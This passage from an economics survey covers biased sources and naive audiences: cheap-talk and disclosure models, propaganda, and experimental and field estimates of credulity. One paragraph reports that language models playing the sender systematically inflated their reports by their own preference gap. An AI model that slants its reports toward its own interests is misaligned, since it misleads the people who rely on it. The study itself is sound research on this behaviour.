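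For example, suppose half of all shares in a market are poor (worth 1), 40% are good (worth 2) and 10% are excellent (worth 3). Half of the analysts are honest. The rest rate every share "excellent" because they want the market to value it as highly as possible. Only honest analysts say "good", so an investor who accounts for the bias values a share rated "good" at 2. "Excellent" ratings from honest analysts make up 5% of all ratings, and those from biased analysts make up 50%. The shares that biased analysts rate are worth 1.6 on average. The investor therefore values a share rated "excellent" at (0.05 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.6)/0.55, or about 1.73, which is less than a share rated "good".

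Biased analysts keep saying "excellent" if enough investors are naive. When 30% are naive, an "excellent" brings an average valuation of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.73 = 2.11, compared with 2 for a "good". If the naive share were below about 21%, some biased analysts would say "good" instead, and investors would trust that rating less too.

In Chen's model, as honest sources and naive listeners both become very rare, the outcome approaches the most informative of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, and strategic sources use only reports at the very top of the scale. In the example with two intervals, they would report figures close to 1 for both "low" and "high". Hardly anyone would be fooled by this extreme inflation. The result also gives a reason to rule out babbling, which the original model could not do without an extra assumption.

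That reason has limits. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, prove a similar result only for equilibria in which a strategic source never sends a lower report in a higher state. They note that without that requirement, any equilibrium of the original game can reappear in the limit in a version with finitely many states, reports and actions.

### Acting on propaganda without believing it

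In the models so far, listeners who decode messages have cared only about matching their actions to the state of the world. Citizens deciding whether to cheer at a rally also care what others do. In *Propaganda and credulity*, Little (2017) studies what happens when a few of these citizens believe the government.

Each citizen chooses a level of support y, and wants it to match both the government's true performance x and the average support ȳ:

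−λ(y − ȳ)² − (1 − λ)(y − x)²

The weight λ measures how much conformity matters. The best choice is λȳ + (1 − λ)x. The government inflates the public news about its performance by d, so the news shows x + d. Naive citizens think that manipulation is impossible and choose x + d. Informed citizens know the truth, but they also know that the naive ones will be too enthusiastic. If they choose x + kd, the average support is x + αd + (1 − α)kd, and their best choice requires

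k = λ[α + (1 − α)k], which gives k = λα / (1 − λ(1 − α))

If one citizen in ten is naive and λ is 0.5, informed citizens behave as though they believed 9% of the exaggeration, even though they know it is false. That share rises to 47% when λ is 0.9 and 91% when λ is 0.99.

The informed majority cannot set the standard, because naive citizens do not know that there is a lie to adjust for. Informed citizens can predict what naive ones will do and move towards them, but naive citizens cannot do the same. Little finds similar results in an extension where everyone knows that the government lies but some people wrongly think that others believe it. Propaganda can therefore change behaviour even when nobody believes it.

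The government gains one unit for each unit of average support and bears a cost that rises ever faster with d. When the naive citizens are completely naive, it chooses the d at which one more unit would cost 1. This choice doesn't depend on the share of naive citizens or on how much people care about conformity. Informed citizens subtract only the exaggeration they expect, so an unexpected extra unit would raise everyone's support by one. The government would therefore use propaganda even if nobody believed it.

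If the naive citizens think manipulation is possible but unlikely, news that is too good makes them suspicious, which discourages the government from exaggerating. This effect is stronger when more citizens are naive or when conformity matters more. Under common assumptions about how performance varies, the government therefore uses more propaganda when citizens respond to it less. This resembles the b/α result, but here the government holds back because naive citizens become suspicious, not because they overreact.

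Little connects this to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen's account of Syria under Hafez al-Assad, where the regime required people to act as if they believed its claims but didn't require them to believe them. If Little is right, large crowds and loud applause are poor evidence of belief, and researchers would have to ask people privately. He does not model the institutions that determine λ, though he suggests that it is higher where people risk punishment for not conforming. He also warns that researchers can explain any political act by assuming that it fools citizens, so they need separate evidence for that assumption.

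*Public Communication in Regime Change games*, by Georgy Lukyanov and Anastasia Makhmudova, assumes that every citizen is naive. A protester gains only if enough others protest for the regime to fall. Neither the regime nor the opposition spends anything on messages when the regime is so weak or so strong that its fate is certain. The paper solves the case in which the burden of protesting is half the benefit of success. In that case, when the regime is on the brink of collapse, the two sides distort by equal amounts, so citizens who believe everything are right on average. If the burden is greater, the opposition distorts more than the regime. The paper also states that a regime on the brink uses no propaganda, but its formulas give a positive amount. Lukyanov and Makhmudova describe the assumption that citizens are naive as a serious drawback.

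Citizens who consider a government's motives can respond to its actions in the opposite way from naive citizens. In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), a government can make protest harder. Naive citizens see only that protest is harder and stay at home. Those who ask why the government acted may take a harsh measure as a sign of fear, and if the government is not strong enough, more of them join the protest.

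## How many people take biased sources at face value

Much of what happens in a mixed audience depends on α, the share of naive people, which can't be derived from theory. Laboratory games give the most direct estimates.

### The game in the laboratory

Cai and Wang recruited mostly UCLA undergraduates to play their game, with five possible states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and preference gaps from 0.5 to 4. In each round, a computer paired two players and assigned their roles, and both learned the state at the end. The audience earned 110 − 10|y − x|^1.4 points and the source earned 110 − 10|y − (x + b)|^1.4, where x is the state, y is the audience's choice and b is the preference gap. If the state was 5 and the gap was 4, an audience that chose 9 earned about 40 points, while the source earned the full 110.

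Wang and colleagues had Caltech students play with gaps of 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and with payoffs that fell twice as fast with each error. Both teams measured how much information reached the audience by the correlation between the state and the audience's action, which is 1 when the two rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Experiment | Preference gap | Correlation in the most informative equilibrium | Correlation observed |
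|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Wang | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| | 2 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| | 4 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |

Less information got through as the gap between the sender's and receiver's interests widened, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. At the largest gaps, babbling is the only equilibrium, but receivers' actions still followed the state to some extent. Experimenters call this excess of honesty and trust *overcommunication*.

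Overcommunication doesn't always help the audience. In Cai and Wang's experiment, with a gap of 2, reports correlated 0.73 with the state, against 0.50 in equilibrium. Audiences followed the reports more closely than equilibrium predicts. Yet their actions tracked the state less well than in equilibrium, because trusting audiences were often paired with sources that exaggerated, and suspicious audiences with honest ones.

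The 580 rounds with a gap of 4 show how far audiences corrected for exaggeration:

| Report | Times sent | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.75 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.25 | 4.29 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.07 | 4.79 |
| 9 | 332 | 5.96 | 6.61 |

Over all these rounds, the average report was 7.18, the average state 4.95 and the average action 5.59. The average slant was therefore 2.23, and the audience's action was too high by 0.64 on average. If a share α of the audience copied the report and everyone else was right on average, the average error would be 2.23α, so α would be about 0.29.

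Counting individuals gives a smaller number. In one session, 32 students played 31 rounds with a gap of 4, sometimes as the source and sometimes as the audience. Cai and Wang assigned a student to a level of reasoning if at least 60% of the student's choices fitted it:

| Behaviour | As source | As audience |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (tells the truth, or believes the report) | 2 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 8 | 3 |
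| Level 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Best reply to how the others really played | 4 | 9 |
| No clear pattern | 8 | 6 |

Only three of the 32, or 9%, consistently took reports at face value, but some of the others seem to have believed reports part of the time. Cai and Wang came close to the real data in a simulation in which the students with no clear pattern behaved like level 0 half the time and at random otherwise. That would put the naive share at 19%. The rest of the error would then come from people who discounted the reports too little.

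Against these sources, an audience that copied every report would have earned 58 points a round, while one that ignored them all and chose 5 would have earned 72. The best reply, worth 77, was to trust the reports a little, choosing 6 after a report of 9 and 2 after a report of 1. Sources would have lost even more by telling the truth than audiences would have by believing the reports, earning 23 points a round instead of the 50 from their best reply.

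Other experiments found similar numbers of truthful sources. Wang and colleagues list 17 sources individually, one of whom consistently told the truth, although their text gives the share as 18%. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had 118 participants in Taiwan play the same game and then a simpler one with only three states. They classified 12% to 14% of sources as level 0 in both games. The share of level-1 sources fell from 39% in the first game to 25% in the simpler one, where more sources were at level 2. These figures cover people who tell the truth, who may not be the same people as those who believe what sources tell them.

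### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

Sources may overcommunicate because they dislike lying, or because they don't think far enough ahead about how the audience will react. If many sources dislike lying, even a fully decoding audience will rely on their reports, so some of the trust in these experiments is not naive.

Wang and colleagues tracked sources' eye movements to look for the cause. The screen showed what each side would earn for every state and action. An audience doesn't know the state, so a source who reasoned from the audience's position would compare the rows for all five states. But sources looked at the row for the true state about five times as long as at each of the others. Sources at levels 1 and 2 tended to look at the payoffs they needed for their level of reasoning. When the gap was 2, sources who looked more at the audience's payoffs distorted more, which is hard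 to explain if guilt restrains people who think about their victims. Sources' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, but this could reflect either guilt or mental effort. Only ten sources in the main experiment gave usable eye data.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the two explanations directly. In their main game, the source sees whether a colour is blue or green, and the audience chooses one of three actions, which pay as follows:

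| Audience's action | Source's payoff if blue | Audience's payoff if blue | Source's payoff if green | Audience's payoff if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A source who sees green and expects to be believed earns 30 by saying "blue" and 10 by telling the truth. Audiences who understand this cannot trust "blue", and in the only equilibrium outcome they always choose the safe action, Z. But telling the truth about green can also be selfish, because a source who expects the audience to choose Z after hearing "green" earns 50 by saying it.

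To learn what players were thinking, Lafky and colleagues put them in teams of two and had teammates exchange opinions about how to play. Nearly all of the sources' truthful behaviour was the best reply to what they believed about the audience, although those beliefs were seldom the ones that equilibrium requires. The same people also reported private information to the experimenter in a task with no audience to deceive, but their honesty there did little to predict their honesty in the game. Sources knew which rounds would count towards the audience's payment and behaved no differently in them.

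This is good evidence that limited reasoning matters more than a dislike of lying or concern for others. It isn't conclusive, because people may prefer to give a teammate a strategic reason when their real one is moral. The result also fits Cai and Wang's data, where the average action was above the average state after every report except a report of 1. That pattern would not appear if audiences had correctly allowed for honest sources.

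### Free text and language models

In the experiments so far, sources chose from a short list of messages. That restriction could itself cause overcommunication, since a person who has to name one number cannot say "somewhere in the upper half". *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 participants in Pittsburgh. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the source wanted the action to be 80 above the state in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the next 15. Some groups sent numbers, while others typed whatever they liked.

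Free text increased overcommunication. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. The audience missed the state by 39.0 on average with text and by 43.6 with numbers, compared with 45.5 in the most informative equilibria. When the gap was 80, sources earned about $1.16 more per round with text, while the audience gained only about $0.14. With three sessions of each kind, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what Minozzi and Woon expected. The experiment gives no reason to think that number-only messages exaggerate how much people trust biased sources.

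Language models behave like sources who expect everyone to believe them. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, play the source in Crawford and Sobel's game, with states from 0 to 1. In the 39,569 messages collected, the models reported the state plus their own preference gap, whereas in equilibrium they would have named an interval. A level-1 source reports the same sum, as does a source in Kartik and colleagues' model when α is 1. With a gap of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0, where a message reveals nothing about the state, to 1, where it reveals everything, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the gap, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. These averages exclude one model that often broke the message format. Telling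 the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The four reasoning models had the ability to play the equilibrium, since they could often name the right interval when told how many it has. However, the messages went to a statistical program that learned to subtract the constant slant, so exaggeration gained the models nothing, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do with an audience that rewarded a better strategy.

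### What sources expect, and whether they exploit it

Sources sometimes misjudge how people will react to a report. *Why don't people lie more* reports three experiments in which sources overestimated how believable true messages are compared with false ones. Such a source will tell the truth when a lie would have worked just as well. In Cohen and colleagues' model, this means the pundit's forecast P(y | m) is wrong in a way that favours honesty.

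Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, studied sources who do exploit their audience. He recruited 750 American social media users, half of them Democrats or Democratic-leaning and half Republicans. Audience members answered factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas commit violent felonies at a higher rate than US citizens. Each source learned the correct answer and chose to send either a true or a false message about it. The audience then rated how likely the message was to be true. Thaler paid some sources according to these ratings, and others earned nothing from them.

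Sources who were paid to seem truthful sent false messages about 7 percentage points more often than unpaid sources, an increase of about a third. They did this mainly when the truth was unwelcome to the audience member's party. Even when two audience members were equally confident in the right answer beforehand, a paid source was 7.1 points more likely to lie to the one whose party would prefer the false answer. Unpaid sources did not treat the two differently. In a second experiment, where sources chose between messages from a computer, the difference for paid sources was 14.5 points. On political questions, most sources were also willing to pay to learn the audience member's party, and they used the information to send more false messages.

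The audience knew whether a source's pay depended on their ratings, but they rated both kinds of source as equally truthful. This failure to think about incentives is not quite the same as taking reports at face value, because people could and did express doubt about the messages. They also rated political messages from members of their own party as 6 points more likely to be true, which was about right, since sources sent true messages to their own party 5 points more often.

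These sources had no stake in what the audience believed about immigrants. They wanted approval, so they slanted their messages toward the audience's wishes, whereas Cohen and colleagues' pundit slants toward the pundit's own. The sources were right that people more readily believe news that flatters their party, but they overestimated the effect. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) also found this tendency, using messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source.

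In *Information Asymmetry and Deception*, an investor sends money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. Only the partner knows the multiplier, and the partner can tell the investor anything about it. Sixty-six percent of partners sent false messages, and almost half of the investors believed the message they received, a much higher share than the 9% to 29% in Cai and Wang's game. Investors could not be sure which way a partner wanted to mislead them, and some partners overstated the multiplier while others understated it.

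*Trust me* (2022) examines a market in which sellers describe the quality of their products. Sellers with poor products lied more when they competed, including sellers who strongly disliked lying. Buyers did not adjust their beliefs enough, and both buyers and sellers were worse off than without competition. An audience that had learned how much to discount the claims of a seller without competitors would therefore be too trusting in a competitive market.

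### Investors and analysts

Stock ratings offer a large field test, because everyone sees the same rating and researchers can observe who trades on it. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar published one in 2007, *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* They used New York Stock Exchange records from the 1990s and early 2000s, and treated the size of a trade as a sign of who had made it. Small trades come mostly from individuals and large ones mostly from institutions. They then compared buying and selling after analysts published their ratings:

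| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |

Small traders followed analysts' stock recommendations literally. Large traders read each recommendation as about one step lower, treating "buy" as "hold", for example, which is the right correction when analysts seldom say "sell". Large traders also discounted recommendations further when the analyst's firm had helped the company issue its shares, but small traders did not.

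This is the closest field evidence on the split between audiences that correct for bias and those that take sources at face value, but it doesn't show what share of investors are naive. An individual who distrusts analysts and ignores a "buy" rating makes no trade, so the records overrepresent those who believed it. Trade size is also an imperfect guide to who is trading, because institutions can split their orders. The safest conclusion is that enough small investors read ratings literally to move the balance of small trades, which is sufficient for an analyst who wants buyers.

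In a second article, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar asked whether analysts take advantage of the difference between large and small investors. Analysts publish earnings forecasts, which large investors pay attention to, and ratings, which small investors mostly follow. An analyst who was sincerely too optimistic about a company would be too optimistic in both. But analysts with a conflict of interest tended to give the company a more favourable rating and a less optimistic forecast than other analysts.

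The pattern suggests that these analysts knew which investors would believe them. But they could have made cautious forecasts without thinking about who reads them. A forecast is easier to check than a rating because the company soon announces its earnings. Managers also like forecasts that are low enough to beat.

### When people know about the conflict

If people are naive only because they don't know about the source's interests, telling them should help. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had looked at the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some participants with the second kind of adviser learned how the adviser was paid.

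Disclosing the advisers' incentives made their advice worse. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The guessers discounted the advice more heavily after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less and the advisers earned more.

The advisers' reaction resembles the prediction in Kartik and colleagues' model that a source exaggerates more when it expects fewer people to believe it. Cain and colleagues suggested another reason, that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Most guessers knew the direction of the slant but underestimated its size, like the partially naive receivers in Kartik and colleagues' model. Such an audience is poorly described by the share of its members who are completely naive.

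### Voters and viewers

Readers can allow for bias more easily in newspaper endorsements. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight, 2011) uses surveys from the American presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2004, which sampled different people each day, to compare readers of a newspaper just before and just after it endorsed a candidate. Endorsements moved readers towards the endorsed candidate, but a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of the Democrat had less effect than one from a neutral or right-leaning newspaper, and the reverse was true for Republicans.

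A decoding reader would react more to a neutral newspaper's endorsement than to a biased one's. Suppose a reader thinks the two candidates are equally likely to be better. A neutral newspaper that endorses the better candidate 80% of the time raises the reader's belief in its choice to 80%. A left-leaning newspaper that always endorses the Democrat when the Democrat is better, and 90% of the time when the Republican is better, raises the reader's belief in the Democrat to only 1/1.9, or 53%, when it endorses the Democrat. A face-value reader would react equally to both endorsements.

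Chiang and Knight's result suggests that the naive share is small for newspaper endorsements, but not that it is zero. Readers of a left-leaning newspaper may already support the Democrat, which leaves fewer people to persuade, although comparing the same paper's readers before and after the endorsement reduces this problem. Endorsements are also unusually simple to interpret, because readers need to know only whom the newspaper usually supports, and many have read it for years.

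The evidence from television news is less encouraging. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a randomly chosen group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week in September 2020. By the end of the month, these viewers knew more than regular viewers who were not paid about topics that CNN had covered and Fox had not, such as the lasting effects of COVID-19, and some of their opinions about the candidates had changed. They were also more likely to agree that Fox would not report something bad that Donald Trump had done.

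The experiment suggests that many viewers had not fully corrected for Fox's choice of stories, since those who had would have had less to learn about what Fox left out. But it can't show what share of viewers took Fox at face value, because even viewers who fully correct for bias learn something from a second channel, and some may have taken CNN at face value instead.

### Why the estimates differ

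The results vary with what the audience has to work out. A newspaper reader needs only the direction of the slant. The guessers in the coin experiment knew the direction but had to estimate the amount, which they underestimated. An investor has to know how analysts use the whole rating scale, which professionals learn as part of the job. Partners in the trust game may lie in either direction, and belief in their messages was close to half. These settings also differ in the stakes, the participants and the measure of belief, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits Hsieh and Wang's finding that play moved closer to equilibrium when the game had fewer states.

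Practice is another possible cause, because Hsieh and Wang's participants always played the simpler game after 20 rounds of the harder one. Cai and Wang found no improvement with practice in their session of 31 rounds with a fixed gap of 4. The correlation between reports and actions was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six, and the audience's earnings fell from 68 to 62 points. Wang and colleagues found a small drift towards equilibrium over 45 rounds.

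People learned more in an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues, which Cai and Wang describe. Participants met each opponent about ten times over 60 rounds, and everyone saw a summary of how other pairs had played. Sources revealed less as the experiment went on, and audiences became less gullible. People may therefore learn more from seeing how a source treats others than from their own results.

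Sources learn too, and Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016) reports an experiment in which two competing sources exaggerated more over time. An audience that always discounts such sources by the same amount will be increasingly misled, even if the discount was right at the start.

The laboratory players saw the true state after every round. An investor eventually sees the share price, but it reflects much more than the quality of the analyst's advice, and a voter may never find out whether a story was slanted, so naivety probably fades more slowly outside the laboratory. Broockman and Kalla's viewers also largely returned to Fox News when the payments stopped, and two months later they had lost most of what they had gained.

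## Misleading by leaving facts out

Most sources in the laboratory games could announce a false number. Many real sources cannot lie, or do not dare to, but they can still choose which true facts to publish. A restaurant can keep a poor hygiene grade out of its window, and a campaign can quote only the polls that favour its candidate.

### Why silence should reveal a bad grade

Suppose an inspector gives every restaurant a grade of A, B, C or D, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a diner, and the four grades are equally common. A restaurant can display its grade for free or hide it, but it cannot display a false grade. Diners know that every restaurant has a grade.

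If no restaurant displayed its grade, diners would expect the average, 2.5, and a restaurant with an A would gain by displaying its grade. The restaurants still hiding their grades would then be those with a B, C or D, whose average is 2, so a restaurant with a B would gain by displaying its grade too. The remaining grades, C and D, average 1.5, so a restaurant with a C would also display its grade. Diners can then conclude that a restaurant with no grade on display has a D. Game theorists call this process *unravelling*.

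Grossman and Milgrom made this argument in their 1981 papers, and Milgrom and John Roberts extended it in 1986 to sources that can make vague statements. Unravelling works because the facts are verifiable. An analyst's "buy" proves nothing in a cheap-talk game because any analyst can say it, but only a restaurant with an A can display one. Diners can therefore assume that a restaurant showing no grade has the lowest one unless it proves otherwise. As a result, even a restaurant that wants as many customers as possible, whatever its grade, ends up revealing how it scored.

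### When some people read silence as average

Suppose a share α of diners are naive and draw no conclusion from a missing grade, so they expect a restaurant that doesn't display one to be average, at 2.5. The other diners work out what a missing grade implies. A restaurant cares about the average expectation of all diners.

Restaurants with an A or a B still display their grades, because silence can never bring them more than 2.5. Restaurants with a D always stay silent. For a restaurant with a C, the choice depends on α. If decoding diners expect both Cs and Ds to be silent, they value a silent restaurant at 1.5, and the average expectation is

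2.5α + 1.5(1 − α) = 1.5 + α

If decoding diners expect restaurants with Cs and Ds to be silent, a restaurant with a C does at least as well by staying silent as by displaying its grade, worth 2, when α is 1/2 or more. If they expect only Ds to be silent, diners' average expectation of a silent restaurant is 1 + 1.5α, so a restaurant with a C displays it as long as α is at most 2/3. When α is between 1/2 and 2/3, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

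| Naive share | Silent grades | Average expectation after silence | Belief bias over all restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, or none | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | D | 1.45 | +0.11 |
| 0.6 | D | 1.90 | +0.23 |
| 0.6 | C and D | 2.10 | +0.30 |
| 0.7 | C and D | 2.20 | +0.35 |

In this model, teaching some people to be suspicious helps those who remain naive, whereas it hurt them in Ottaviani and Squintani's model of false reports. If the share of naive diners falls from 0.7 to 0.3, restaurants with a C start displaying their grades, and the remaining naive diners stop overestimating them.

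### Experiments on silence

Unravelling is only partial in the laboratory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that sources in its game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the audience to react, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many audience members assumed the withheld information was better than it was.

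Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, built on this design with students in Nottingham. A source drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either revealed it or stayed silent. The audience earned more for guessing the number accurately, and the source earned more when the guess was high. Sources revealed 97% of 5s, 91% of 4s, 71% of 3s, 25% of 2s and 7% of 1s. The audience knew roughly how often sources revealed low numbers but underestimated how often they revealed middling and high ones, and so overestimated the chance that a silent source had a good number.

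Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, ran a similar game in Munich with numbers from 0 to 5 and 78 participants. After silence, the audience's guesses averaged about 1.65, while the hidden numbers averaged about 1.25. The guesses clustered around 1, close to the right answer, and around 2.5, the average of all six numbers. This pattern would be expected from a mixture of people who decode the silence and people who take it naively.

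These participants learned the true number after every round, and their guesses after silence fell from 38% of the scale in the first five rounds to 27% in the last five. Sources reacted as the restaurant example predicts, revealing a 2 about a fifth of the time at first and two-thirds of the time by the end. But the audience never became sceptical enough.

### Films that critics could not see

Film studios usually show films to critics before release, but they sometimes withhold them. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, used these withheld films to test unravelling outside the laboratory. If filmgoers drew the right conclusion about quality from missing reviews, a withheld film would earn about as much as a reviewed film of the same quality.

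A second article by the same three economists, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), covers 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics. Critics eventually rated the withheld films about 32 points lower than the others on a 100-point scale. Yet they earned 20% to 30% more than other films with similar ratings, budgets, advertising and numbers of cinemas. Filmgoers also rated the withheld films lower than the critics' scores predicted, which suggests they had expected something better.

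The study cannot show that withholding a film caused the extra revenue. Studios may withhold the films whose audiences care least about reviews, and horror and suspense films were much more common among the withheld ones. The regressions control for genre, but not for everything a studio knows about its film. The extra revenue was statistically significant only from 2006 onwards. Studios withheld about 18% of films in that period, compared with 6% before, so they may have been learning that filmgoers did not see withholding as a sign of a bad film.

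### Vague statements

A source can also publish something true but imprecise. A college that ranks tenth will call itself a "top 10" college, and a wine label that names only France probably does not belong to a bottle from Bordeaux. Deversi and colleagues study sources that may name any range containing the truth. Naive people take the middle of the range, and decoding people take the bottom, as in Milgrom and Roberts's argument. In the restaurant example, this gives:

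| True grade | Statement | Naive diner expects | Decoding diner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | "A" | 4 | 4 |
| B (3) | "B or better" | 3.5 | 3 |
| C (2) | "C or better" | 3 | 2 |
| D (1) | nothing | 2.5 | 1 |

Every restaurant except the worst now says something about its grade. Decoding diners work out every grade exactly, but naive diners overestimate B, C and D. A rule that allowed restaurants to state only their exact grades would help naive diners, but it could hurt decoding diners, who could no longer tell a C from a D if both stayed silent.

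Deversi and colleagues prove that, in their version of the game, the rule against vague statements improves accuracy on average, whatever the naive share. In the restaurant example, it lowers the average squared error from 0.61 to 0.48 when the naive share is 0.7, and from 0.26 to 0.17 when the share is 0.3.

In their experiment, another 80 participants played the game with ranges. Most sources named a range from the true number up to 5, as the theory predicts, although those with a 1 more often stayed silent. The audience guessed about 25% of the way up from the bottom of the range, while the true number was on average 13% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 43% of the audience as naive, counting anyone who chose the exact midpoint in at least 15% of the rounds where the source had not revealed the number. This lenient standard may explain why the share is higher than Cai and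 Wang's 9% to 19%.

The experiment supports the ban on vagueness only weakly. The ban reduced the average error by 0.06 on the five-point scale, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the 70% of cases where the source behaved as the theory predicts, the reduction was 0.16 and statistically significant. Deversi and colleagues chose this restriction after seeing the data, arguing that professional marketers make fewer mistakes than students.

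### Picking the best of many facts

Unravelling assumes that the source could show everything. A newspaper has limited space and a job applicant may send only a few references, so an audience cannot treat every missing fact as bad news. Milgrom's 1981 article also covers a source with this kind of limit, which shows the most favourable facts it has.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 414 students in New York. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, compared with 10% in a yellow one, and the rest carried B, C or D. The source saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the audience one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The audience then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the source earned more when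 that probability was higher.

If the source shows one ball and always picks its best, the meaning of an A depends on how many balls it could choose from:

| Balls drawn | Chance of having an A, red urn | Chance of having an A, yellow urn | Decoding belief in "red" after an A | Naive belief after an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.82 |

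When sources have 50 balls to choose from, nearly all of them can show an A, so an A is almost no evidence of the urn's color. A naive audience would treat the A as a random draw and overestimate the chance that the urn is red by 0.32 on average, even though every ball it saw was genuine.

The audience in the experiment noticed the selection but underestimated it. Its average guess after an A was 0.82 when the source had one ball and 0.64 when it had 50. If all the non-naive members had guessed 0.50 in the 50-ball case, the naive share would have been (0.64 − 0.50)/(0.82 − 0.50), or 44%. The true share was probably lower, because some sources with a yellow urn chose not to show an A, so the correct guess after an A was slightly above 0.50.

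Farina and colleagues compared the error people make about selected evidence with the error they make about silence. When sources could show every ball they had, they showed only about two-thirds, and the audience's guesses after complete silence were 10 to 15 points too high on a 100-point scale. When sources had 10 or 50 balls but could not show them all, they nearly always showed as many as they could, and the guesses were 5 to 12 points too high. The errors were similar in size, but people saw selected evidence in almost every round and silence in only about a third. A fixed share of naive people, who take whatever they see or don't see at face value, could explain both errors.

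Other researchers call the failure to account for how evidence was selected *selection neglect*. Farina and colleagues list Benjamin Enke's 2020 article among the earlier work on it. They note that most of that work studied people making decisions alone, without a source that had a stake in their decisions choosing what they saw.

A wider choice of facts does not always make a source less informative. Farina and colleagues measured the information that got through by the correlation between the urn's colour and the guess:

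| Balls shown | Balls drawn | Equilibrium | Perfect reader of these sources | Actual audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

A source that draws ten balls and shows the best three reveals more about its urn than one that shows three at random. A source with a red urn has at least three As among its ten balls about 90% of the time, compared with only 7% for a yellow urn. With 50 balls, the figure for a yellow urn rises to 89%, so seeing three As no longer tells the audience much about which urn the source has.

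When a source chooses which true facts to report, its audience can end up with a less precise estimate even if it fully corrects for the source's bias. *Persuading with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021) models a source that sees many true anecdotes and sends one to an audience, which knows that the two of them prefer different actions. If the audience can see the rule for choosing the anecdote, the source does best with a rule that is unbiased and as informative as possible, which selects an anecdote close to the typical one. If the audience cannot see the rule, even a small difference in preferences pushes the source towards extreme anecdotes. The audience corrects for this and is right on average, but extreme anecdotes are rarer and less informative about the typical case. It may therefore learn more from a source that shares its preferences and knows one anecdote than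 from an expert who has different preferences and knows thousands.

### Omission or a false statement

A source that fears being caught has good reasons to leave facts out rather than misstate them. The SEC could compare Blodget's published ratings with his e-mails, but there was no rating to compare for shares that Merrill Lynch never covered. Farina and colleagues point out that proving a source selected its facts requires direct evidence of intent or enough cases to show a pattern that chance would not produce. A regulator also has trouble telling whether a silent firm is hiding information or has none.

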